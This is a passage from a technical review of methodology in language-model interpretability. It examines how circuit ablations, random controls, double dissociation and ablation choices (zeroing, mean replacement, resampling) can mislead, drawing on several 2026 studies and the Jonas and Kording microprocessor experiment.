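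### Building a circuit from single examples

Three of the tasks are multiple-choice. One consists of questions about the colour of an object in a short passage, and the other two are an easy and a hard set of school science questions (ARC Easy and ARC Challenge). The remaining tasks are two-digit addition, logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)", and sentences in which the model has to name the person who receives something. The models are Qwen3-4B and two versions each of Gemma 2 (2B) and Llama 3.2 (3B).

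Li and Subramani paired each of 1,000 examples per task with a corrupted prompt that looks similar but has a different answer, for instance because two names have changed places. They then scored every part of the model:

score = (output on the corrupted prompt − output on the original) · gradient

The gradient measures how much small changes in the part's output change the log-probability of the right answer. The product estimates the effect of patching in the part's output from the corrupted prompt, without a separate run for every part. One attribution method, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over five steps between the two prompts. The other, RelP, replaces the gradient with a signal computed by rules like those of LRP.

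In the main experiments, Li and Subramani took the top 10% of parts as each example's circuit, and the task's circuit consisted of the parts that appeared in at least half of the 1,000 example circuits. They did all this at a coarse grain, where the parts are whole attention heads and MLP blocks (234 to 1,188 per model), and at a fine grain, where the parts are single MLP neurons (229,376 to 350,208 per model).

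### Necessity and the specificity gap

To test a circuit, Li and Subramani zeroed it and measured accuracy on 200 new prompts. They compared the result with zeroing a random set that had the same number of parts and the same mix of heads and MLP blocks, but none of the circuit's own parts:

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

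This measure involves only one task. For the second measure they also removed the circuits of the other five tasks, one at a time, and tested the first task again:

specificity gap = fall in accuracy without the task's own circuit − average fall without each other task's circuit

Three invented tasks show how the two measures can disagree. The intact model is 100% accurate on all three, and the table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, after each removal. Each random set is the same size as the task's own circuit.

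| Task tested | Addition circuit removed | Names circuit removed | Colours circuit removed | Random set removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 80 | 75 | 85 | 10 |
| Names | 5 | 20 | 5 | 20 |
| Colours | 20 | 10 | 60 | 10 |

For addition, necessity is (90 − 20)/100 = 0.7, but the gap is 80 − (75 + 85)/2 = 0, because the other circuits matter as much on average as the addition circuit does. Names has a necessity of 0 and a gap of 15 points, which could happen if its circuit were larger than the other two. Only colours scores well on both measures, with a necessity of 0.5 and a gap of 45 points.

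### The results at two grains

The table gives the real results. Reuse is the share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit, given as a median over models and tasks. The other columns are averages. The last column comes from repeating the experiment with mean replacement, using averages over the corrupted prompts.

| Parts | Attribution | Reuse | Necessity | Specificity gap, zeroing | Specificity gap, mean replacement |
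|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points | 6.9 points |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points | 36.1 points |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points | 30.7 points |

At the coarse grain, the same parts recur on most examples, and removing them does more damage than removing random ones. But removing another task's circuit does nearly as much damage as removing the task's own. With RelP, this difference averages 5.4 points, but it is about 13 points in both Gemma models and between −1.0 and 1.1 in the other three.

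The coarse circuits also depend more on the attribution method than on the task. The EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks have an overlap J (the measure used earlier for refusal rows) of 0.56 on average, while the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task have an overlap of 0.23. In the Gemma models, EAP-IG finds identical circuits for logic and names.

### Most of the MLP blocks are in every coarse circuit

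Li and Subramani's counts of heads and MLP blocks suggest that the gaps are small because each circuit contains most of the model's MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, the addition circuit consists of the top 10% of heads and MLP blocks, 70 in total, and includes all 28 MLP blocks. In Gemma 2 2B, the addition circuit includes about 24 of the 26 MLP blocks. The paper's tables imply that the EAP-IG circuit contains more than half of the model's MLP blocks in all 30 combinations of model and task.

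A model that has lost most of its MLP blocks can probably do none of these tasks, so removing any of the circuits will do about the same damage and the gap will be close to zero. The result shows that these circuits are too large to isolate a task, but a smaller set of heads and blocks might. When Li and Subramani kept only the top 1% of parts, the addition circuit was specific in most of the models, but at 5% nearly all the gaps had disappeared.

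The counts also raise a problem with the random control. If a circuit contains more than half of the MLP blocks, too few remain outside it for a matching random set. The control for EAP-IG therefore cannot have had the same mix of parts as the circuit, and the necessity of 0.56 may partly reflect that MLP blocks matter more than heads. Li and Subramani do not explain how they drew the random sets in these cases.

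The controls are also not matched for depth. At the fine grain, where every part is an MLP neuron, the control matches the circuit only in its number of neurons, which can come from any layer. The necessity figures may therefore contain errors from comparing different depths.

These problems affect the specificity gap less because it uses no random sets. The same attribution method chose the other tasks' circuits, so they should have the same bias toward certain depths and toward parts that matter for every task. A part like unit G in the toy network would probably be in all six circuits, so the damage from removing it would cancel in the subtraction.

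### Shared and exclusive parts

Even if two circuits overlap heavily, the parts unique to one might be specific to its task. Li and Subramani tested this by splitting each pair of coarse circuits into shared parts and parts found in only one, then removing each group separately. For this test they used a stricter definition of a circuit, requiring each part to appear on all 1,000 examples.

Removing the common parts did the most damage on every task except addition. Removing a task's exclusive parts generally harmed the other tasks at least as much as its own, and for logic, names and colours it did little more damage than removing a random set. Removing addition's exclusive parts, by contrast, reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on average on the other tasks. A coarse-grained analysis can therefore find task-specific parts once the common parts are excluded.

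In Llama-3.2-3B, the six EAP-IG circuits share 17 parts: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of the heads sends about three quarters of its attention to the beginning-of-text token. Another attends mostly to the body of the prompt, especially the tokens relevant to the task, such as digits in sums and names in the sentences about people. This head may do similar work for every task. If so, its presence in the addition circuit is little evidence about how the model does addition. Parts of general importance would be shared even if two tasks used different algorithms, although earlier studies had interpreted shared parts as a sign of the same algorithm.

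### Neuron circuits are specific but rarely recur

When the circuits are fine-grained, removing a task's own circuit does far more damage than removing another task's. The gap is at least 17 points in every model with either attribution method. It shrinks as the circuits grow, to 18.1 points (EAP-IG) and 14.8 points (RelP) when each example's circuit contains the top 30% of neurons.

The gap does not correct for circuit size, which varies widely among the neuron circuits. In Gemma 2 2B, the EAP-IG circuit for colours has almost 6,900 neurons, so removing it might do the most damage to its own task just because it is so large. ARC Challenge is more convincing because its circuit has only about 170 neurons, while the other five average about 2,600. Removing those 170 neurons cut accuracy on the task by more than half, but removing another task's circuit cut it by less than a third on average.

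These neurons are only a small fraction of those the model appears to use on any one example. An example's circuit in Gemma 2 2B has about 24,000 neurons. If 4% of them belong to the task's circuit, fewer than 1,000 recur in at least half of the examples. The others could be noise from the attribution method, or the model could use different neurons for different sums.

The names task is evidence that models do use different parts on different examples. Removing its neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. Li and Subramani examined the task more closely in Gemma 2 2B using *features*, patterns of activity that a separately trained network extracts from the residual stream. Removing the 256 features that recur across the names examples also left accuracy at 100%, but removing each example's own top features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20 nats. They conclude that the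 recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that identify the right person differ between examples. If so, a circuit made only of recurring parts would omit the parts that produce the answer.

The logic task also showed no gap in Gemma 2 2B, but the test could not have found one, because the model got 51% of the held-out expressions right and guessing between "true" and "false" gives 50%.

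### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists have long faced the same problem with brain damage. A *single dissociation*, where a patient can do one task much better than another, is weak evidence for separate brain systems, because the second task may just be harder and suffer first from any damage. The double dissociation mentioned earlier comes from this field and requires a second patient with the opposite pattern. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, gives an example from reading. Patient KT could read every regular word and every made-up word, but only 47% of irregular words. Patient WB could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest made-up ones. Many researchers inferred that the brain has one system for looking up whole words and another for applying spelling rules.

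Two patients can show opposite patterns of impairment even when both tasks depend on the same resource, if the tasks depend on it in different ways. Suppose a patient with light damage scores 60% on task 1 and 90% on task 2, and a patient with heavy damage scores 40% and 10%. Each patient is better at a different task, but the first scores higher than the second on both, so different amounts of damage to one system can explain the scores. Bullinaria calls this a resource artefact. The explanation fails if each patient scores higher than the other on one task.

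The specificity gap is the right comparison here because it holds the task fixed and varies which circuit is removed. If two tasks are each harmed more by removing their own circuit than by removing the other's, the two removals cannot differ only in how much they damage one shared resource. However, a positive gap averaged over the other five circuits does not guarantee that this pattern holds for every pair of tasks.

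Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found a double dissociation in small transformers trained to follow one of two rules, depending on the first token of the prompt. Under one rule, the network had to copy a token from the prompt, and under the other it had to ignore the prompt and give an answer memorised in training. In six of the seven networks that learned both rules, removing the attention heads from three of the four layers impaired copying and spared the memorised answers, while removing the MLP blocks from those layers did the opposite. The seventh network did not show this dissociation, so learning two different rules does not guarantee that they depend on separable parts.

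The reverse inference, from a double dissociation to separate modules, is also unsafe. Bullinaria cites a list of systems without modules that can produce a double dissociation, including systems with overlapping processing regions. In very small artificial networks, a single neuron can act as a module and produce a double dissociation by accident. Bullinaria found that damage to larger networks without modules usually produces only single dissociations, but that a strong double dissociation can arise between common irregular words and rare regular ones. The cognitive scientist Nick Chater concludes that double dissociation is not a general rule for discovering modules. He adds that even a single dissociation can be valuable if it rules out a whole class of theories.

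### The Donkey Kong transistor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied neuroscience methods to a machine that engineers fully understand. They simulated the processor of an early Atari games console transistor by transistor and had it start three games: *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Then they disabled each of its 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether each game still drew its first picture.

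Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. These transistors resemble the parts of a language model that are important for tasks in general. Disabling any one of another 200 stopped two games, and any one of another 186 stopped only one. Those 186 look impressive by this report's standards, because each is necessary for one game and irrelevant to the other two, and disabling a random transistor would seldom have the same effect. A transistor whose loss stopped only *Donkey Kong* and another whose loss stopped only *Space Invaders* would form a perfect double dissociation.

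But the processor's transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding two numbers, and none is devoted to *Donkey Kong*. A game fails if it needs an operation that has been disabled. Jonas and Kording call the apparent specialisation grossly misleading and doubt that it would carry over to other games. They suggest that removing parts would be more informative if the processor performed a single operation over and over.

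The same doubt applies to the neuron circuits. Removing the addition circuit harms addition more than the other five tasks, but none of those tasks involves arithmetic. The neurons might compute sums, or they might be needed to read or write any number. Including tests of subtraction, dates and number copying would help distinguish these possibilities.

Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor by forcing it to stay on, which can cause damage that removing it would not. Another way of disabling the transistors might have produced a different list from the 186 they found.

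### Does the ablation method change the result?

For Li and Subramani's circuits, the choice of ablation made little difference. The average specificity gaps were slightly larger with mean replacement than with zeroing. The accuracy drops from the two ablations correlated at 0.97 at the coarse grain. For neurons, the correlation was 0.86 with EAP-IG and 0.80 with RelP.

Sufficiency tests can be much more sensitive to the replacement method, because they disable everything outside the circuit. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports circuits for completing code documentation, which it evaluated by patching all other connections with values from a corrupted prompt. Using mean values instead reduced the accuracy of circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B to zero, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still reached 92%. These results fit the idea that the method matters more when more of the network is disabled.

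Makou and colleagues report a case in which an apparent specialisation depended on the ablation. Five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, continued a repeated sequence of random words. The task was the same in all five conditions, but four drew their words from different frequency bands, from rare to common in the models' training data, and the fifth mixed the bands. For each condition, they searched for the connections the model needed, and they found somewhat different circuits.

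To test whether the differences mattered, they started with the connections common to all five conditions, added those found for only one condition, and ablated the rest. If the added connections were specialised, accuracy should have risen more in the condition they came from than in the others. The table gives the average rise in percentage points for the same condition and for other conditions, under three types of ablation. Resampling means patching in values from a corrupted prompt.

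| Model | Resampling: same / other | Zeroing: same / other | Mean replacement: same / other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 12.2 / 9.9 | −11.5 / −12.7 | 11.5 / 9.9 |
| Pythia-160M | 30.4 / 28.2 | 12.7 / 12.7 | 40.1 / 38.6 |
| Pythia-410M | 45.0 / 43.4 | 0.1 / 0.2 | 36.1 / 29.3 |
| Pythia-1B | 51.3 / 48.5 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 42.7 / 35.8 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 75.6 / 73.3 | 0.4 / 0.3 | 14.1 / 9.3 |

With resampling, the added connections help their own condition by about 2 points more than the others, a significant difference in all five models. This advantage nearly disappears with zeroing, and with mean replacement it is not significant in any model. Makou and colleagues conclude that the small advantage comes from resampling rather than real specialisation.

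The figures support only part of this conclusion. In the three largest models, zeroing leaves accuracy so low that the added connections hardly help in any condition, so no advantage could appear. Under mean replacement, the advantage in those models is 5 to 7 points, which is larger than under resampling, though not significant. Pythia-160M supports the conclusion most clearly, because under zeroing the added connections still give a gain of 12.7 points, the same in every condition.

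The earlier caution about comparing significance also applies to ablations. Makou and colleagues acknowledge this for a second task, in which the model chooses between "is" and "are". One model had a significant advantage with resampling but not with the other two ablations. When they compared the ablations directly, no difference remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

The evidence that the circuits function similarly is stronger than the evidence about ablation. Under resampling, connections found for one condition gave the other conditions 81% to 97% of the benefit they gave the condition they were found for. The same circuit-finding method did detect specialisation in the small transformers with two rules, where connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

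## When the random control is itself mismatched

Random parts can differ from the chosen ones in ways unrelated to the hypothesis, which makes a result harder to interpret. In the refusal experiment, for example, no penalty kept rows that matter for ordinary text out of the random set. In a study of how language models represent concepts, a mismatch produced almost the whole result, and the author withdrew the claim after correcting the control.

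### One early layer against several later ones

Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, studied 17 concepts, such as negation, urgency and deception, in 29 language models. For each concept, Henry used about 250 pairs of sentences, with one sentence in each pair expressing the concept and the other not. At any layer, subtracting the average activation for the sentences without the concept from the average for those with it gives a *concept direction*. This direction changes from layer to layer.

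Henry divided each model's layers into segments, each around a peak in the separation between the two groups, and proposed that the direction has settled by the end of a segment. Each segment's *handoff layer* is the layer right after it, or the model's last layer if the segment runs to the end. A concept has 2.21 segments per model on average.

The edit removes the concept direction from the activations at every handoff layer. If h is an activation and u the direction, scaled to length one, then

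h′ = h − (h·u)u

Removing the direction u = (1, 0) from h = (3, 4) gives (0, 4). Henry then measured how much of the separation between the two groups remained at the model's last layer. If settling matters, removing the direction at handoff layers should leave less separation than removing it at other layers.

Later layers have an advantage in this test whether or not the direction has settled. After an ablation, the remaining layers can partly rebuild the concept from other information, and an ablation near the end leaves few layers to rebuild it. Henry therefore needed control layers at the same depth.

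The first version of the paper, from May 2026, used one control layer per concept and model, chosen to be as close as possible to the *first* handoff layer. But the edit covered all the handoff layers, an average of 2.57 in the cases where this control was possible. The control layers had a mean depth of 0.363, where 1 is the end of the model. The handoff layers had a mean depth of 0.639, and the deepest one for each concept averaged 0.958. The control therefore differed from the edit in the number of layers and also in depth, which the control was supposed to hold constant.

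In the second version, from August 2026, each handoff layer had its own control layer at the nearest available depth. The table compares the two designs, both run on the newer data.

| | One control layer | One control layer per handoff layer |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations of concept and model | 382 | 493 |
| Handoff layers did better | 94.5% | 53.3% |
| Average advantage of handoff layers | 41.9 points | −5.7 points |

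A test on the win rates of the 29 models gave p = 0.456 for the corrected design, so the 53.3% is indistinguishable from chance. (The first version had reported an advantage of 32.5 points, which Henry could not reproduce.)

The average of −5.7 points is negative because of GPT-2 and GPT-2 Medium, which averaged −73.1 and −145.0 points. In both, ablation at the handoff layers often *increased* the separation, for reasons Henry could not establish. Without them, the average is +1.9 points, so the negative figure doesn't mean that the control layers were better. Also excluding two Gemma models, whose directions can't be estimated reliably from 250 pairs, raises the average to +3.6 points (p = 0.037). But Henry ran two statistical tests on each of four selections of models, and only this one of the eight p-values was below 0.05. Henry sensibly treats the remaining advantage as unproven and has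 withdrawn the claim that settling adds to the effect.

Another random control in the same paper did not expose the problem because it varied the direction but kept the layer fixed, so it could not test the choice of layer. Removing the concept direction at the handoff layer reduced separation by 66.3% on average, compared with 0.07% for a random direction, and the concept direction had a larger effect than each of the ten random directions in all 472 cases.

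### Layers where any removal is destructive

Even an exact layer match can give a weak test if removing almost anything from that layer ruins the model. Xu met this problem in the sequence task described earlier. Removing the five chosen heads from layer 0 of OLMo 1B lowered accuracy by 80.5 points, while removing random heads from that layer lowered it by an average of 57.5 points, with a standard deviation of 18.1 across ten random sets. The chosen heads' effect was therefore only 1.3 standard deviations larger than the random average.

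Removing the chosen heads could not have done much more damage, because it left no accuracy to lose. Even if the behaviour depended entirely on those heads, removing them could have lowered accuracy by only 23 points more than the average control did. The experiment therefore does not settle how much more important they are than random heads. An earlier control used a single random draw, which lowered accuracy by only 40.7 points and made the chosen heads look twice as important as random ones instead of 1.4 times as important.

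The controls for the same task in Pythia 1B were even more scattered. Editing the chosen heads lowered performance by 38 points, while editing the random sets had effects ranging from a loss of 73 points to a gain of 1, averaging a loss of 21. Xu attributes this to layer 0 here too, but the five chosen heads are in layers 1, 2, 3, 7 and 8, and the random heads came from the same layers. A few individually essential heads, like the rare catastrophic rows described earlier, would better explain the scatter.

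A result from OLMoE, a model with about a billion active weights, is much clearer. The task was to name the person who receives something. The five chosen heads, in layers 9 to 12, attend from the end of the sentence to the right name. Removing them lowered accuracy by 18 points. Removing ten random sets from the same layers, one set at a time, lowered it by 0.5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 5.1, so the drop from removing the chosen heads was 3.4 standard deviations larger than the random average.

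Xu summarises this result as a 34-fold difference, which suggests more precision than the data allow. The average of ten such draws has a standard error of about 1.6 points. If the random sets had averaged a loss of 1.5 points instead of 0.5, the ratio would have been 12. Ratios become unstable when the control has almost no effect, so the difference measured in standard deviations is a better summary.

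For tasks whose chosen heads are in layer 0, Xu recommends relying on a different group of heads spread over other layers. This avoids the weak control but does not answer the question about the layer-0 heads. Removing one or two heads at a time might answer it, because the random sets would then leave most of the accuracy intact. Measuring the probability of the right answer would also help, since it avoids the floor in accuracy.

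### Why an average of a few draws misleads

When one layer is far more fragile than the rest, the average of the random draws depends mostly on how often they include it. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* provides the figures for a worked example. Its small Qwen model has 24 layers, six with ordinary attention and 18 with a cheaper substitute. Removing the six attention layers raised perplexity from 7.6 to 625. The control was the five random removals described earlier, only one of which included layer 0. Their mean perplexity is

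(204,370 + 4 × 350)/5 = 41,154

Removing attention looks 66 times less damaging than removing random layers when compared with this mean, but it is almost twice as damaging as the other four draws. The paper cautions that the control varies widely (its standard deviation is 81,609, twice the mean), but still presents the factor of 66 as a measure of redundancy.

More draws would not solve the problem. Six layers out of 24 include layer 0 a quarter of the time, so if these perplexities are typical, the mean of a very large number of draws would be about

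0.25 × 204,370 + 0.75 × 350 ≈ 51,000

With five draws, there is also a 24% chance (0.75⁵) that none includes layer 0. The mean would then have been near 350, and the same experiment would have suggested the opposite conclusion. With a single draw, as in the two original studies of image-reading heads, the conclusion depends on whether that draw includes layer 0.

Averaging the loss instead of the perplexity reduces the influence of the extreme draw, but not enough. It gives a typical perplexity of up to 1,250, still twice that of the attention removal. The median would be less sensitive to that draw, and a paper with five draws can list them all.

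A better solution is to restrict which layers the random control can draw. The control should exclude layer 0, which is not an attention layer, so the edit could never have removed it. It should also exclude the attention layers, because an unrestricted draw of six layers contains 1.5 of them on average and so partly repeats the edit. Removing a neighbouring layer of the other type in place of each attention layer would solve both problems.

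The same difficulty affects the paper's comparison of the hybrid model with an ordinary transformer of similar size. Removing six random layers multiplied perplexity by about 5,400 in the hybrid and by about 641,000 in the transformer. The paper takes this as a sign that the hybrid tolerates damage better. Both figures are means over a few draws. Without the layer-0 draw, the hybrid's figure would be about 46, so the difference may depend on how many draws in each model included a fragile layer.

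### Activity and the size of the change

A random control matched in depth and number can still differ in other ways, such as how often its parts are active. A part that is hardly ever active is a poor control because removing it rarely changes anything. This matters most for *latents* (another name for the features in Li and Subramani's study of the names task), since each latent is inactive on most text.

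In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain everyday matters while steering it towards an unrelated topic. In 3.8% of the answers, the model broke off with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right" and then gave a better answer. Zeroing 26 latents that distinguish on-topic from off-topic answers reduced this rate to 2.8%. As a control, they zeroed three random sets of 26 latents that fired about as often and as strongly as the chosen ones. The rate was then 4.2%, not significantly different from the original 3.8%.

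Without the matching, editing a set of random latents might have been almost the same as making no edit. But McKenzie and colleagues measured how active the latents were while the model wrote without steering. In steered answers that ended in self-correction, the chosen latents fired 4.4 times as strongly during the off-topic part as in answers without self-correction. If the random latents did not rise in the same way, the two edits were no longer equally large during that part. McKenzie and colleagues also used only three random sets.

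For steering, the obvious property to match is the length of the push, as in the English-to-Chinese test described earlier. *Steering the Language Axis* also reports the reverse test, from Chinese to English. Chinese characters made up 89.0% of the unsteered output, 86.6% after a random push and 0.1% after a push along the language axis, so pushes of this length do not generally change the language.

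The same paper compares two ways of computing a language direction. The raw vectors differ greatly in length, so using the same strength setting for both would have made one edit much larger than the other. At matched lengths, the paper's own method switched the output from English to Chinese in 24.5% of cases, and the alternative, contrastive activation addition, did so in 11.2%.

When an edit removes a direction, unlike when it adds one, the size of the change depends on how much of the activation lies along that direction. In a space of d dimensions, a random direction accounts on average for 1/d of an activation's squared length, or 0.024% if d is 4,096. Henry points out that this explains why random directions reduced separation by only 0.07%, and why the ratio between concept and random directions grows with the width of the model. The control rules out that removing *any* direction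 destroys the concept, but almost any direction along which the activations vary strongly would be a harder test.

### Equal numbers of weights, unequal edits

Matching the number of edited parts does not always match the size of the edit. Cui, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DV-Lens*, edited columns of weight matrices in 21 models to change the answers to factual questions. (A column contains the weights that carry one input number to all the outputs.) For each concept and each matrix, they computed a direction d of length one that promotes the concept's words in the final output. They then changed the selected columns w in one of two ways:

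- ablation: w′ = w − λ(d·w)d
- steering: w′ = w + λ‖w‖d

Here λ sets the strength and ‖w‖ is the length of the column. At the most successful settings, ablation worked in 61 of 66 cases and steering in 28 of 66. As a control, Cui and colleagues edited the same number of random columns.

For steering, this is a reasonable match, since the size of the change depends only on λ and the length of the column. For ablation, the size also depends on d·w, which measures how strongly the column is associated with the concept. If all columns have length 1 and λ = 1, ablation changes a chosen column with d·w = 0.3 by 0.3. A random column in 4,096 dimensions typically has a d·w of magnitude about 0.016, so ablation changes it by about a nineteenth as much. The random edit might then fail because it barely changes the model.

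Matching only the total number of rows can hide a similar difference. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, a row of the gate matrix has 4,096 weights and a row of the down matrix has 14,336, so zeroing 1,000 down rows removes 3.5 times as many weights as zeroing 1,000 gate rows. The study of lesioned multilingual models lists general disruption from lost weights as a rival explanation. A control can exclude that explanation only if it removes as many weights as the lesion, which is ensured by drawing as many random rows from each matrix as the lesion removes from it.

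### Matching too much

Matching the random parts on every measurable property can remove the effect under test, because some of those properties may be part of how the chosen parts produce the behaviour. Epidemiologists call this *overmatching*. A study that compared smokers only with non-smokers who had the same amount of tar in their lungs could miss much of the harm that smoking does.

The ablation in *DV-Lens* is an extreme case. Increasing λ for the random columns would make the random edits as large as the chosen ones. Drawing only random columns with equally high values of d·w would also match the size, but a high d·w is what connects a column to the concept, so the control would consist of more columns of the kind under study.

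Choosing a control is harder for the self-correction latents. If the random latents are matched on activity in unsteered text, the chosen latents may have had more effect simply because they were more active during the off-topic passages. Matching on activity in those passages would rule this out, but firing when the model goes off topic may be how the latents contribute to self-correction. An effect that survived the stricter matching would therefore be strong evidence for the chosen latents, while the loss of the effect would be ambiguous. The image-reading heads passed a test of this kind, because masking them still had an effect when the random heads paid as much attention to the image.

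Henry's corrected control may be overmatched. For a segment that ends before the last layer, the nearest control is the layer just after the handoff layer. A segment that runs to the end of the model has no later layer, so Henry took the control from inside the segment. This happened at least once in 453 of the 493 cases. The test therefore mostly compares neighbouring layers. If a direction settles gradually, it will be nearly as settled in the neighbouring layer, and the test will show little difference even if settling matters.

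In the other 40 cases, every control layer came from outside its segment, and the handoff layers beat the controls in only 16. These results show no sign of a hidden advantage, but 17 of the 40 cases come from one model with faulty stored data.

In a looser comparison, by contrast, Henry used equal numbers of handoff layers and layers where separation peaks, and the handoff layers did better in 69.2% of cases. They are never shallower than the peak layers, and Henry concludes that depth explains most of their advantage. This is the simplest explanation, and the withdrawal was right either way, because there was no longer evidence for settling. But on Henry's account the direction settles towards the end of a segment, so depth and settling increase together. If the control is only loosely matched on depth, either could explain the advantage, but matching it closely also removes most of the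 difference in settling that the comparison is meant to test.

Comparing different concepts at the same layer could separate the two. The 17 concepts have segments that end at different depths, so the same layer of a model may be the handoff layer for negation and the middle of a segment for urgency. Ablating each concept's direction at that layer, one at a time, would vary settling while keeping depth and the number of layers the same. Some concepts may be easier to suppress than others, so the comparison would need many layers where the roles are reversed.
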